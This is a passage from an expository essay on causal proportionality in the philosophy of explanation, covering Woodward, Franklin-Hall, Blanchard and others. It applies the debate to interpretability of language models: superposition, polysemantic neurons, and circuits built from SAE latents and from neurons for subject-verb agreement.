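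Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of the effect gives the share of the uncertainty about pecking that the cause removes, while dividing it by the entropy of the cause gives the share of the cause's detail that helps predict pecking. The exact shade scores 1 on the first measure but only 1/3 on the second, because two of its three bits don't help predict a peck.

Gebharter and Eronen define both of these ratios, but as measures of specificity. They call the ratio for the effect the specificity of the cause, and take it to measure how much control the cause gives over the effect. For proportionality they divide by the joint entropy, the uncertainty about cause and effect taken together. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, supplied an equivalent measure, which runs in the opposite direction. The relation between the two is

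$\dfrac{I(Y; \hat{X})}{H(Y, \hat{X})} = 1 - \dfrac{H(Y \mid \hat{X}) + H(\hat{X} \mid Y)}{H(Y, \hat{X})}$

The two terms in the numerator on the right match the two clauses of Woodward's original condition. $H(Y \mid \hat{X})$ is large if the cause leaves out something that matters, which violates clause (a). $H(\hat{X} \mid Y)$ is large if the cause contains differences that don't matter, which violates clause (b).

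Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz proposed a measure of proportionality in 2017, but later descriptions of it differ. According to Gebharter and Eronen, the idea was to maximise mutual information while minimising $H(X \mid Y)$, which penalises surplus detail. Kinney and Lombrozo describe the measure as the average amount of information that interventions on the cause transmit about the effect. That version doesn't penalise surplus detail, so the exact shade scores as high as red.

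All these numbers depend on how often each value of the cause occurs. Griffiths and colleagues show that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. If Sophie's trainer shows her a scarlet target half the time and never uses the other reds, "scarlet or not" scores 1 on every ratio in the table. Likewise, if every plural subject in a set of test sentences is "keys", then "the subject is 'keys'" will look as good an explanation of "are" as "the subject is plural".

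The ratios can also miss a failure of exhaustivity. A variable with only the values "scarlet" and "cyan" scores 1 throughout, because the calculation covers only the situations in which the variable has a value.

### What a coarse cause cannot do

Gebharter and Eronen ask whether higher-level causes, such as mental states, can have powers or explain things that their physical realisers can't. They conclude that proportionality doesn't help answer this question. The value of a fine variable determines the value of any coarse variable built from it, so the coarse variable can't contain more information about the effect. Its specificity therefore can't exceed the fine variable's, and equals it only when the finer detail is conditionally irrelevant.

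In one of Gebharter and Eronen's numerical examples, a detailed cause has four equally likely states, which give the effect probabilities of 50%, 80%, 20% and 20%. A coarse variable merges the first two states and the last two. By the joint-entropy measure, the coarse variable is more proportional than the detailed one (0.085 against 0.069). But it removes only 15.8% of the uncertainty about the effect, compared with 19.5% for the detailed variable, because it no longer distinguishes 50% from 80%. The more proportional cause is therefore less useful for answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, which is what Woodward wants from an explanation. Gebharter and Eronen infer that Woodward in effect abandoned proportionality for specificity when he moved from (P) to (P*).

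The mathematics is hard to dispute, but how much it shows depends on what one expects from an explanation. If all that matters is answering such questions, no coarse explanation can be better than a complete fine-grained one. But a coarse explanation can be better if surplus detail is itself a defect, as clause (b) implied, and the joint-entropy measure is then a reasonable way to compare the two. Gebharter and Eronen set aside practical advantages such as ease of use.

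They also doubt that exact conditional irrelevance is common. If a mental state leads to another with a probability of 0.7 when one brain state realises it and 0.69 when a different one does, the condition fails. They expect many such cases in the brain because it is complex, but they offer no measurements. In a neural network, one can test the condition by running the interventions. This fits Woodward's remark, in the slides for a talk, that the appropriate level is always an empirical matter.

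### The coarsest variable with a definite effect

Fang and Zhang (2024) bring back the preference for coarse variables without a penalty for detail. They start from causal feature learning, a method that Chalupka and colleagues developed for finding, say, which property of an image causes a given behaviour when the raw data are pixels. The method groups two detailed states together exactly when interventions that produce them have the same effect:

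$x_1 \sim x_2 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(x_1)) = P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(x_2)) \text{ for every value of } Y$

Applied to Sophie's eight shades, this produces two groups, red and not red. On Fang and Zhang's definition, a variable is enough for an effect if each of its values has a definite effect, however that value comes about. The variable is proportional if it is enough and no coarser version of it is enough. This extends Yablo's two conditions, enough and required, to variables and probabilities. Fang and Zhang also count "scarlet or cyan" as a finer version of "red or not", since scarlet is a way of being red and cyan is a way of not being red. On their account, "red or not" can therefore be preferable when the information measures give a tie.

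They prefer the coarse variable because the claim about it is more informative. If "red or not" makes a difference to pecking and each of its values has a definite effect, the same is true of every finer version, including "scarlet or cyan" and "crimson or amber". The coarse claim therefore entails the fine ones, but they don't entail it.

That is a good argument about claims of the form "X causes Y", but it has less force against explanations of Hitchcock's kind, which include the function relating X to Y. A complete list of the eight shades and Sophie's response to each already implies that she pecks at all the reds and nothing else.

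Fang and Zhang's definition also groups states together only if their effects are exactly equal. In Gebharter and Eronen's example with probabilities of 50%, 80%, 20% and 20%, it selects a variable with three values, because only the last two states have the same effect. The joint-entropy measure gives that variable 0.084, just below the 0.085 of the two-valued variable that also groups the 50% and 80% states. If the probabilities were 70% and 69% instead of 50% and 80%, Fang and Zhang's definition would still separate those two states. In a network where almost every change to an activation shifts the output probabilities a little, the coarsest variable that meets this standard could be nearly as detailed as the activations.

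Kinney and Lombrozo think people often accept some loss of information when they choose a coarse variable. If one brand of cigarettes were slightly more carcinogenic than the others, a person who wanted to avoid lung cancer could still reasonably think in terms of smoking or not smoking. Kinney has proposed testing such a choice by asking how much someone would pay to learn the value of each variable before acting. If they would pay no more for the finer one, the coarse one is good enough for them. Woodward does not want proportionality to depend on individual interests. In his reply to Kinney and Lombrozo, he says he had in mind cases like the gas, where the coarse variables preserve almost all the information about what makes a difference. For most activations in a network, nothing guarantees that a coarse description will preserve that much, so a researcher who uses one has to say how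 large a difference in the output to ignore.

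## Whether proportionality can select a level

Sophie's pecking should be an easy case for proportionality, because calling the target red instead of scarlet loses no information about when she pecks. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's account fails to favour red even here. Woodward's supporters had hoped to show that explanations in biology, psychology and economics are sometimes better than explanations in physics, and not just easier to use. The argument against them runs as follows:

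1. On Woodward's account, a minimal explanation of an event consists of a true causal claim that links two variables, plus the value that the cause variable had. For example, direct sunlight makes Andrew sneeze, and Andrew was in direct sunlight.
2. Anything that can take at least two values is a variable.
3. Every event therefore has a huge number of minimal explanations, from the extremely detailed to the extremely general.
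4. To favour the moderately general ones that scientists give, the account needs a further requirement that picks them out.
5. The requirements on offer are condition (P), exhaustivity and stability, and no combination of them does this.

Franklin-Hall supports the last premise by adding the requirements one at a time. Each time, she constructs a variable that meets all the requirements so far but gives an explanation no scientist would offer.

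### Finer descriptions and inner workings

The argument concerns only one kind of comparison. Suppose a car crashes on a bend at 50 mph and would have crashed at any speed above 30. One explanation uses a variable with the values 50 mph and 20 mph, and another uses "over 30" and "not over 30". Both describe the car's speed, in more or less detail, so Franklin-Hall calls this a coarse-fine comparison. The values of one variable restrict those of the other, since a car can't do 50 mph without exceeding 30. (A wet road and an angry driver may also both have caused the crash. Any combination of the two is possible, so they are distinct variables, and choosing between them isn't a question of level.)

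A macro-micro comparison is between a whole and its working parts. One can explain a car's acceleration by the pressure on the pedal, treating the engine as a black box, or by the engine's parts and how they interact. Proportionality cannot be used to choose between these explanations, because its definition compares single cause variables and the description of the engine involves many. Woodward's more basic standard is that a better explanation answers more questions about what would have happened. This standard always favours the description of the engine, which answers every question the pedal explanation answers and also covers what would happen if a broken part cut the link between pedal and acceleration.

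This limits what proportionality could do for explanations of Pythia-1b even if all the objections failed. The plural range along the number direction is a coarser description than an exact value within that range. But "the subject's number determines the verb" is a macro explanation, while the circuit of neurons and head 7 is a micro one. Woodward's basic standard favours the circuit explanation, because it also covers what happens when a researcher ablates head 7. Some comparisons don't fit neatly into either category, and Franklin-Hall accepts that many real explanations differ both in what they describe and in how finely they describe it.

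### Scarlet rather than cyan

Condition (P) amounts to a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect. "Red or not" matches "peck or not" in this way, but so does a variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan. Both therefore satisfy (P) equally well.

Earlier discussions missed this because they took "the target was scarlet" to mean "scarlet rather than not scarlet", which the account does not require and which wrongly implies that Sophie would ignore crimson. The same construction works for any event that has a cause. One value is the precise state of affairs before the event, and the other is any equally precise state that would have led to a different outcome. Such pairs are easy to find in a network. For example, the complete sets of activations for "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" match "are" and "is" one to one.

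McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, replies that a variable must cover every possibility for the kind of property it represents. If Sophie's target is a paint chip from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan, "scarlet or cyan" is a good variable. If the chip could be any colour, we should not use that variable, because it has no value for beige or olive green. The right variable therefore depends on what we take to be possible, which McDonald regards as a normal feature of causal claims.

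Fang and Zhang reach the same conclusion without excluding the variable, because it is a finer version of "red or not" under their definition, which selects the coarser of the two.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, explains the preference using Woodward's view that the purpose of explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. Since any change to cyan is a change to a colour other than red, the red explanation includes all the information in the scarlet-cyan explanation and also covers all the other colours.

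These replies work for the scarlet and cyan example if a good variable should cover more than two shades. Franklin-Hall anticipates this requirement and argues that it creates a worse problem.

### Red, food or a tickle

On her formulation, exhaustivity requires the values of a cause variable to cover all the circumstances that might bring about the event or its absence. Suppose Sophie would also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum electrically. We can define a variable with one value for "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and another for "none of these". It matches pecking one to one and covers more circumstances than "red or not", so by this standard it should give the better explanation, even though it tells us hardly anything about why Sophie pecked.

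The problem is general, because almost every event could come about in more than one way. Ecologists may explain a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers. An exhaustive variable would combine the foxes with floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes that collapse the warrens.

We could try to avoid this by using the values "a red target is present" and "no red target is present". These cover every case, but they imply that Sophie won't peck without a red target, which is false if someone is stimulating her cerebellum.

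Woodward answers that red targets, food and tickling need separate variables. A causal graph then has an arrow from each of them to pecking, and it shows that a blindfold would block the effect of the red target but not the effects of the other two. If we combine the three into one variable, the graph has only one arrow and loses this information. Woodward's rules are that a variable should be a well-defined target for a single intervention, and that we should separate factors that work through different pathways and that we can manipulate independently.

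These rules give the right result for Sophie, but *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that they need precise criteria for what counts as one pathway or one intervention. This is a practical difficulty for networks. Head 7 in Pythia-1b outputs 256 values, and a researcher can set each one independently. Woodward's rule about independent manipulation, which prevents overly general variables, therefore seems to require 256 variables. That could be too detailed, since one direction carries nearly all the information about number.

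Franklin-Hall also considers an explanation with several variables. She objects that if the variables only have to be exhaustive together, "red or not" loses its advantage over "scarlet or cyan", because other variables can cover whatever "scarlet or cyan" leaves out. McDonald's rules prevent this, because a variable for the target's colour must cover every colour the target could have. Tickling can accompany any colour, so it belongs to a separate variable.

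Fang and Zhang's definition solves the problem only if someone has already separated the colours from everything else. Their method groups together all the states that have the same effect. If the initial list of states contains only colours, the result is "red or not". But being tickled in front of a blue target has the same effect as seeing a red one, so if the list also contains combinations of colours with tickling and feeding, the method puts these two states in the same group and produces the variable that Franklin-Hall warned about.

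### Interventions that would have made a difference

Blanchard has the most developed reply. He distinguishes two ways one variable can cover more cases than another. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window at 3.8 m/s, and any speed above 3 m/s would have broken it. "Faster than 3 m/s or not" covers more cases than "3.8 m/s or 2 m/s", and the extra cases are alternatives to the original ones, since a rock can't have two speeds at once. "Faster than 3 m/s, or a bomb went off nearby" also covers more cases, but the bomb is distinct from the throw, and both could happen.

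Only the first kind of extension preserves all the information about interventions. We can infer from the red explanation that changing the target's colour alone, to something other than red, would have stopped Sophie from pecking. We cannot infer this from the explanation that combines red, food and tickling. Intervening on the combined variable requires controlling all three factors, and the explanation covers only what would have happened if none of them had been present. Given only that explanation, Sophie may have pecked because someone tickled her, in which case changing the target would have made no difference.

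Blanchard therefore restricts exhaustivity to alternatives. This removes the reason for preferring the combined variable but doesn't give a reason for preferring red, so he adds a principle he calls Specificity. Under this principle, if a general explanation lists several distinct factors, and intervening on only one of them would have changed the outcome, the explanation that names just that factor is better. Listing tickling suggests that preventing it might have stopped the pecking, which is false if nobody tickled Sophie.

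Specificity gives no reason to prefer scarlet to red. A target can have only one shade at a time, so changing it to a colour other than red would have stopped the pecking, whichever shade of red the target had been.

Blanchard limits this account to explanations of single events. An explanation of one peck at a red target should leave out food and tickling, which can also make pigeons peck but did not cause that peck. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, though, a list of all the possible causes is a good answer. Similarly, an explanation of one prediction by Pythia-1b should leave out any route the model did not use, but an account of what makes the model choose plural verbs should mention every route.

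The boundary between the two kinds of question is not always sharp. One of Blanchard's reviewers gave the example of four islands connected by bridges, where two of the islands have an odd number of bridges. No route crosses every bridge exactly once and returns to the start, and the usual explanation is that at least one island has an odd number. Specificity implies that we should name the two islands responsible. Blanchard accepts this but also keeps the general fact. Without it, the explanation would suggest that giving those two islands an even number of bridges is enough to make such a route possible, when removing a bridge from each might leave the other two with odd numbers.

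A further worry is that ordinary causes may also count as disjunctive. The red target might have been a tile or a shirt, which are distinct objects that could both be present, so "a red target" looks like another list of distinct factors. Blanchard replies that the phrase refers to the particular object Sophie saw and describes it as red. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* suggests that many ordinary causes would still count as disjunctive on his criterion unless he adds some metaphysical assumption. His reply seems right for the tile, because there is an obvious object to refer to. It is less clear what the corresponding object would be when the cause is a pattern of activations that could have occurred in different neurons.

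### Building in the background

The last requirement is stability. A causal relationship is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. Red targets make Sophie peck only if there is enough light and the nerves from her eyes to her brain are intact. Food may instead make her peck only if enough air is moving to carry its smell. If one variable combines red targets and food, its relationship to pecking depends on both sets of conditions and is therefore less stable. We might hope that exhaustivity favours general variables, stability favours specific ones, and the best explanation lies in between.

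Franklin-Hall avoids the trade-off by building the conditions into the variable. One value is "a red target with enough light and intact nerves, or food with enough moving air", and so on for every complete set of circumstances in which Sophie would peck. The other value covers all the circumstances in which she wouldn't. This variable still matches pecking one to one and covers every case. It is also as stable as the laws of physics, because no background conditions are left to change. But it is useless as an explanation of why Sophie pecked on this occasion.

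Blanchard's Specificity would remove the food and the tickling again, but the light and the nerves are harder to remove. "Red target, enough light and intact nerves" is longer than "red target", but it isn't a list of alternatives, and every item in it made a difference. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reports Jens Jäger's response that proportionality selects a whole cause of this kind, and context determines which part we mention. This is reasonable, but it means that proportionality does not determine where a cause ends and its background begins. In Pythia-1b, the background to the number signal includes all the parameters and a large share of the other activations. An explanation that included all of these would be close to a complete listing of the model's parameters and activations.

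### Restricting the variables

All three constructions depend on counting anything with two values as a variable. (The same permissiveness causes trouble for the functions that map network states to the variables of an algorithm.) Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists have to exclude some variables from the start, and she considers how they might do it. Admitting only the variables scientists use would work, but then the theory would only describe what scientists do.

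One option is to appeal to naturalness, which Yablo was willing to trade off against proportionality. Interventionists dislike it because it is metaphysical, and Blanchard adds that it is unclear how we would find out which properties are natural. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* replies that laws and counterfactuals, which accounts of causation routinely use, are no less mysterious. A bigger problem is that naturalness may give the wrong answers. When Lucy drops a rock on a sandcastle, "Lucy dropped that rock" seems at least as good an explanation as "some object with enough momentum hit it", yet the second isn't obviously less natural.

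Verónica Gómez Sánchez raises a related objection. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red and at yellow targets, and physicists discover that all red and yellow things, and nothing else, reflect a special kind of photon that the pigeon's eyes don't detect. "Red or yellow" would turn out to be a fairly natural property, but citing it to explain the pecking would still combine two causes for no good reason.

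Cohesion is a more promising option. A cause is cohesive if the different ways of realising it are similar, as shades of red are but a red target and a tickle are not. Strevens applies the idea to the process leading from cause to effect rather than to the cause. On his version, if Sophie's brain handled dark and light shades very differently, "dark red" might be the right description of the cause even though light red would also have made her peck.

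Any such proposal needs a measure of similarity. Strevens takes one from physics, but many good explanations in psychology and economics cover processes that are physically very different. Brian Weatherson argues that an explanation needs to be cohesive only by the standards of the science that uses it, and Rubenstein also prefers high-level similarity. But then a theory meant to tell us which level is appropriate has to start with the similarities that matter at some level. It is also unclear whether cohesion means a high average similarity or an unbroken region in the space of possibilities. A strict ban on disjunctive causes would go too far, since Carolina Sartorio argues that some causes really are disjunctive.

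The distance between a network's activation vectors is an easy measure of their similarity. By that measure, the plural range along Pythia-1b's number direction is cohesive if it is one continuous interval. But nearby vectors do not necessarily have similar effects, so researchers would have to test this for each case.

John Campbell proposes that we prefer variables we can currently manipulate. We can change what people do much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, and this might be a reason to explain their behaviour psychologically. Franklin-Hall objects that the right level would then depend on our present technology, and that astrophysicists explain things nobody can manipulate. In a neural network, the proposal excludes almost nothing, because researchers can set any activation or combination of activations to any value.

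### Contrasts and ordinary causes

Franklin-Hall objects that the requirement can't choose between levels. Sober and Shapiro (2012), in *Against proportionality*, reject the requirement itself. They consider two justifications for the rule that a causal claim should mention no more than is needed to bring about the effect. One is that claims that break the rule are false, and the other is that they are inappropriate to say. They answer both with the idea that causal claims contain contrasts. It is true that Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet rather than cyan, but false that she pecked because it was scarlet rather than crimson. If every causal claim has such a contrast, mentioning the exact shade need not make a claim false or misleading.

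They also give a numerical example, which Blanchard describes. Suppose that Y takes the value 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, "Y was 6 because X was 3" hardly seems worse than "because X was 3 or 22". Yet the second claim groups the values exactly as clause (b) of condition (P) requires. This objection helped persuade Woodward to drop the clause. Blanchard doubts that it justifies treating an explanation that cites the exact shade as no worse than one that cites red. Cohesion would explain the difference between the two cases, since the shades of red form a continuous range, while 3 and 22 share only their effect.

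Many everyday causal claims also look disproportionate. Socrates died from drinking hemlock, but he would also have died if he had eaten it instead. McDonald, who defends the strong view that causes must be proportional, thinks drinking it can still be the cause. We normally assume that the only alternative to drinking the hemlock was not drinking it, so drinking it is proportional to his death. Even if there were hemlock leaves on the table, Socrates could have both eaten and drunk the poison, so eating and drinking need separate variables. If we hold fixed that he ate none, his death depends on whether he drank. "Consuming hemlock" becomes the proportional cause only if his jailer had to buy either the leaves or the drink, and Socrates was bound to consume whichever the jailer bought. In that case, most of us would also say that consuming hemlock caused his death.

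Neil McDonnell and Brad Weslake deny that our judgements are sensitive to context in this way, because people agree about such cases even when nobody has specified the alternatives. McDonald uses Grice's conversational rules to reply that listeners assume the speaker has mentioned everything relevant, so they all fill in the same ordinary background. That explains the agreement well enough, but McDonald also holds that "drinking hemlock" and "consuming hemlock" aren't competitors, because each fits a different range of alternatives. The "consuming" description merely holds in more situations. Proportionality can therefore compare two descriptions only after we have fixed the alternatives, and fixing them may already determine the result.

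The pigeon and hemlock examples are also unusually simple. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo point out that Woodward discusses deterministic cases in much more detail than probabilistic ones, although he mainly wants to analyse claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Woodward's criterion counts against lossy compression, meaning a coarser description that loses some information about the effect. A preference for "red" over "scarlet" is no evidence about such cases, because "red" loses no information about whether Sophie pecks. Most choices between descriptions of a network involve some loss, so intuitions about Sophie are a weak guide to them.

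### Passengers and backups

Two other problems arise even when everyone agrees on the level. The first is that irrelevant conditions, such as the existence of black holes, can accompany the real cause. Woodward's version and List and Menzies's version both have this problem unless the relevant situations include some without black holes. Patching one activation at a time solves it for networks, but only if researchers accept combinations of activations that no text would produce.

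Backup causes are harder to handle. Suppose Suzy breaks a window with a rock, and Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't. An equation on which the window breaks whether or not Suzy throws is accurate, but it isn't parsimonious, because both values of the cause lead to the same effect. An equation on which the window stays intact unless Suzy throws is parsimonious but false. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* suggests evaluating the equation with Billy's behaviour fixed as it actually was, so he doesn't throw. This doesn't help if both throw and either rock would have been enough to break the window.

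Blanchard uses a more refined view of causation for such cases. Suppose two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote. The first vote is a cause of the result because changing it would have changed the outcome if the second person had voted against. With this refinement, Specificity still selects the red target over the combined variable when Sophie sees red while someone tickles her. The philosophers who develop such accounts agree on their general form but disagree about which hypothetical circumstances we may use.

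The problem matters for networks because of self-repair, in which other parts take over when a researcher ablates one. The corresponding test would disable the backup and then patch the part in question. But this alters the network, and without an agreed rule for hypothetical circumstances, it is unclear when the result applies to the original network.

### Objections still without an answer

The scarlet-cyan variable is no longer a serious problem, and Blanchard gives good reasons for rejecting the variable that combines red targets, food and tickling. Other difficulties remain:

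- **The range of alternatives.** McDonald's rules and Fang and Zhang's definition both give an answer only after someone has decided what could have happened instead.
- **Counting variables.** Nobody has a criterion for separate pathways or separate interventions that works when every number in a vector can change independently.
- **Cause and background.** Proportionality doesn't determine which of the conditions that made a difference belong in the explanation.
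- **Backups.** Proportional causes are hard to define when something else would have produced the same effect, and the available repairs depend on disputed hypothetical circumstances.
- **Wholes and parts.** Proportionality offers no reason to prefer an algorithm to the circuit that carries it out.

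## Single neurons as causes

A neuron's activation is a single number that a researcher can set directly, so it meets Woodward's demand that an intervention have a well-defined target. This makes neurons look like good candidates for causes, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. The AI company Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. If we know only that such a neuron was active, we don't know which of these things was in the input.

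Polysemantic neurons seem to be common. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short descriptions of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of them (under 2%). This is an imperfect measure of polysemanticity, because a neuron may track one property that GPT-4 doesn't recognise. A comment under the essay gives a hypothetical example in which a researcher who knows little thermodynamics finds a direction that tracks entropy. The direction responds to heat but also to gases mixing, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it is polysemantic.

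### Storing more features than there are neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that very small networks do this. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction even if it has far more features than neurons. The drawback is interference, in which reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

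Their network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature, $b$ is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, the network had to represent five features with only two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile, because nothing removes the interference between them.

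Three features in two neurons are enough to see the problem for causal claims. Suppose that each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and that the directions for the three features are $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. To read feature 2, project the two activations $a$ and $b$ onto its direction and cut off negative results:

$\text{reading} = \max(0,\; -0.5a + 0.87b)$

| Features present | Neuron A | Neuron B | Reading for feature 2 |
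| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A has the value −0.5 for both feature 2 and feature 3, so its value doesn't show which one is present. The reading identifies the feature as long as only one is present at a time. When features 2 and 3 are both present, the reading drops to 0.5, the same as if feature 2 were present at half strength. When all three are present, the activations cancel out and are the same as when no feature is present.

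How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, two or more appear together in about 1% of the texts that contain any of them. If each appears independently in half of texts, the figure is 57%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

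(Strictly speaking, A and B are not neurons in the sense that Elhage and colleagues prefer. They reserve the word for units with a nonlinearity of their own, because only then does the network have any incentive to line features up with single units. Without one, we could rotate all three directions by the same angle and the network would work just as well, although each unit would respond to a different mixture.)

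A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a network can multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ by using the identity $xy = (x+y)^2/4 - (x-y)^2/4$. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the neurons involved would seem to respond to both $x$ and $y$, even though the network has plenty of room to represent the two features separately. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that random starting parameters can also lead to polysemantic neurons, even when neurons outnumber features. How a neuron became polysemantic makes little difference to proportionality, which depends on whether the value of that one neuron determines the effect.

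### One neuron is too little, all of them too much

Suppose the network produces an output whenever the reading for feature 2 is above 0.3, and only feature 2 is present in this text. Neuron A's value of −0.5 is *a* cause of the output by the minimal test, since raising A to 1 while leaving B alone would lower the reading to 0.25 and stop the output. But if A is at −0.5 and B is at −0.87, there is no output. A's value therefore has no definite effect, and it isn't enough for the output on Fang and Zhang's definition. It fails Woodward's conditional irrelevance for the same reason, because changing B still alters the output with A fixed.

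Extra precision about A wouldn't help, unlike in the case of Sophie the pigeon, where "coloured" is too general and we can fix the description by using the more specific "red". A has the value −0.5 whether feature 2 or feature 3 is present, so having that value isn't a determinate of any feature, meaning a more specific way for that feature to be present. We therefore can't use Yablo's test to rank the neuron against the feature.

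The value of −0.5 isn't required either. With B at 0.87, the output would occur for any value of A below 0.9. Someone might reply that B is part of the background, in which case "A is below 0.9" is exactly proportional. But B changes from text to text along with the features, and those changes decide whether the output occurs. (Neuron B on its own does better in this example, since it is at 0.87 only when feature 2 is present. It still misses the text with features 2 and 3, where B is at 0 and the output occurs.)

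The complete list of activations, A at −0.5 and B at 0.87, is sufficient for the output but includes unneeded detail, because the pairs (0.5, 0.87) and (−1, 0) lead to the same output. Yablo's test does apply here, because having exactly these two activations is one specific way of having a reading above 0.3. The more general condition, a reading above 0.3, screens off the exact pair and is both sufficient and necessary for the output.

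So the proportional variable is a weighted combination of the neurons' activations, which captures the one quantity that matters and leaves out any variation orthogonal to it. With two neurons, this omits little detail. But Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, at most 512 of which could have had their own neuron.

### Agreement circuits built from latents and from neurons

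If superposition is as widespread as this suggests, explanations that use neurons should need far more parts than explanations that use features. Two groups tested this prediction on subject-verb agreement and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of every layer's attention heads and neurons in Pythia-70M, and on the residual stream. They took pairs of sentences that differ in the number of the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and its singular counterpart. They estimated the effect of patching each latent and kept the latents with the largest effects. To test the resulting circuit $C$, they applied mean ablation to everything outside it and measured faithfulness:

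$\dfrac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$

Here $m$ is the average verb preference, $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. (They measured from layer 2 onwards, because earlier parts mostly handle particular words and so needn't carry over to new sentences.)

The latent circuits were far smaller than the neuron circuits. Removing a few nodes from the latent circuits eliminated the behaviour, while eliminating it with neurons required removing hundreds.

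Part of this advantage comes from how they counted nodes. Their SAEs missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in activations, and they put the missing part back as an error node, which counts as one node although it is a whole vector. They accept that such a node isn't fairly comparable to a single neuron, and they found that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Their most readable circuit, an 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause, was also far from complete, with a faithfulness of 0.21.

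A bigger issue is what Marks and colleagues called a neuron. A layer multiplies its neuron activations by a matrix to produce the output it adds to the stream. They used the word "neuron" for any coordinate of a vector inside the model, whether or not it had passed through a nonlinearity, and their baseline consisted of output coordinates. Each of these mixes contributions from all the neurons in the layer. One active neuron adds a multiple of its fixed vector to the output, which can change every coordinate, so a cause that involves one neuron may look as though it involves thousands of parts.

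Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, with the same kinds of sentence and the same measure of faithfulness, but included the neuron activations before the matrix. Circuits made of these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, and only somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents. The remaining difference depended on how they chose the neurons. Like the earlier study, they had used integrated gradients, which estimates a part's effect by adding up the network's sensitivity at several steps between two activations. They then switched to the method from *RelP*, which holds the network's nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the given text and needs only one sensitivity calculation. With this method, circuits of about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness.

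| Model | Parts of the circuit | Selection method | Size | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | Latents and error nodes | Integrated gradients | Under 100 | Over 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | Output coordinates | Integrated gradients | About 1,500 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neuron activations | *RelP* | About 200 | Nearly 1 |

The rows come from models of very different sizes, so the comparison within Llama is better evidence about neurons than the contrast between the studies. Arora and colleagues also found neuron activations competitive with latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A larger SAE dictionary made little difference to the size of the latent circuits in those models, though dictionary size does change what individual latents respond to. Their results undermine the earlier study as evidence against neurons, but they don't establish how small a circuit of neuron activations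 would be in Pythia-70M.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* has the same problem in another experiment, which trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses. The training data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier mostly learned to detect gender. Its accuracy for profession on balanced data was 61.9%. Ablating 55 latents that a person judged irrelevant raised this to 88.5%, while ablating the 55 neurons most involved in detecting gender raised it only to 75.5%. We would expect this if neurons mix gender with useful information, but these were again neurons in the loose sense.

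Being in a small circuit also doesn't make a neuron a proportional cause. The 200 neurons, with each neuron counted separately at each word, preserve the verb preference jointly, which doesn't show whether any one activation has a definite effect. The count also leaves out the attention heads that carry information between words. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The evidence on readability still favours features. In Anthropic's small model, a human evaluator who didn't know which were which scored features much higher than neurons.

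### Neurons that track one property

Some neurons match a recognisable property. Elhage and colleagues mention curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier, and their small networks produced both polysemantic neurons and neurons that represent a single feature. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers of language models tend to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers include neurons dedicated to high-level features.

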